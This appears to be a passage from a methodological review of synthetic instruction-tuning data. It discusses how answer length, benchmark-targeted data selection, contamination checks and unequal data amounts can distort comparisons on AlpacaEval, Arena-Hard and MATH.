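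Peng and colleagues count an average of 762 tokens per answer in SynthQuestions, compared with 214 in OpenHermes. A student trained on longer answers will usually write longer ones. The SynthQuestions ablation gives only one AlpacaEval figure, without specifying the measure, so length could account for some of the apparent benefit of documents.

Preference tuning can produce an even more misleading score. Zhu and colleagues trained their Llama 3 8B student on pairs of answers written by Llama 3 70B. The student then scored slightly higher than the 70B model on AlpacaEval 2, with a raw win rate of 33.8% against 33.2%. But on Arena-Hard, which has more difficult questions, the student scored 24.8% and the 70B model scored 44.5%.

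The choice of examples can favor a benchmark even if none of them copies its questions. Zhu and colleagues adapted their seven selection criteria from Arena-Hard's developers, then used Arena-Hard as one of their main tests. ServiceNow used one benchmark both to target weaknesses and to report progress, which raises a similar concern. Selecting data for the intended use is sensible, but the resulting score isn't a neutral comparison with data built for another purpose.

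Synthetic data may also be contaminated with benchmark questions, which the generator may reproduce from a web document or from the teacher's memory. Peng and colleagues searched their data for any run of 13 tokens that also appeared in the benchmark tests and found none. That rules out long exact copies, but the search could easily miss a mathematics problem with new names and numbers. In the earlier OLMo experiments, comparing meanings revealed far more near-copies than comparing words.

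As a stronger check, Alemohammad and colleagues divided one set of generated text by how similar it was in meaning to GSM8K questions, then trained a separate model on each part. Both models improved about equally, so close copies of test questions probably didn't cause the gain.

Unequal amounts of data can reverse a ranking. On Llama 3 8B, Zhu and colleagues compared SynthQuestions, their set of one million examples, with published results for MAmmoTH2, which used 10 million examples plus other mathematics and code datasets. MAmmoTH2 scored 35.8% on MATH and SynthQuestions scored 22.7%. With 100,000 examples from each on Qwen2.5-7B, SynthQuestions led 41.2% to 35.5%. Although the base model also changed, the second comparison is better evidence of the average quality of the examples, and the first is mainly useful for choosing between complete recipes.

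Training sets with equal numbers of examples can also contain different amounts of text. If the average answer lengths hold for the samples of 100,000 examples, the student trained on SynthQuestions saw about 76 million tokens of answers, and the student trained on OpenHermes saw about 21 million.
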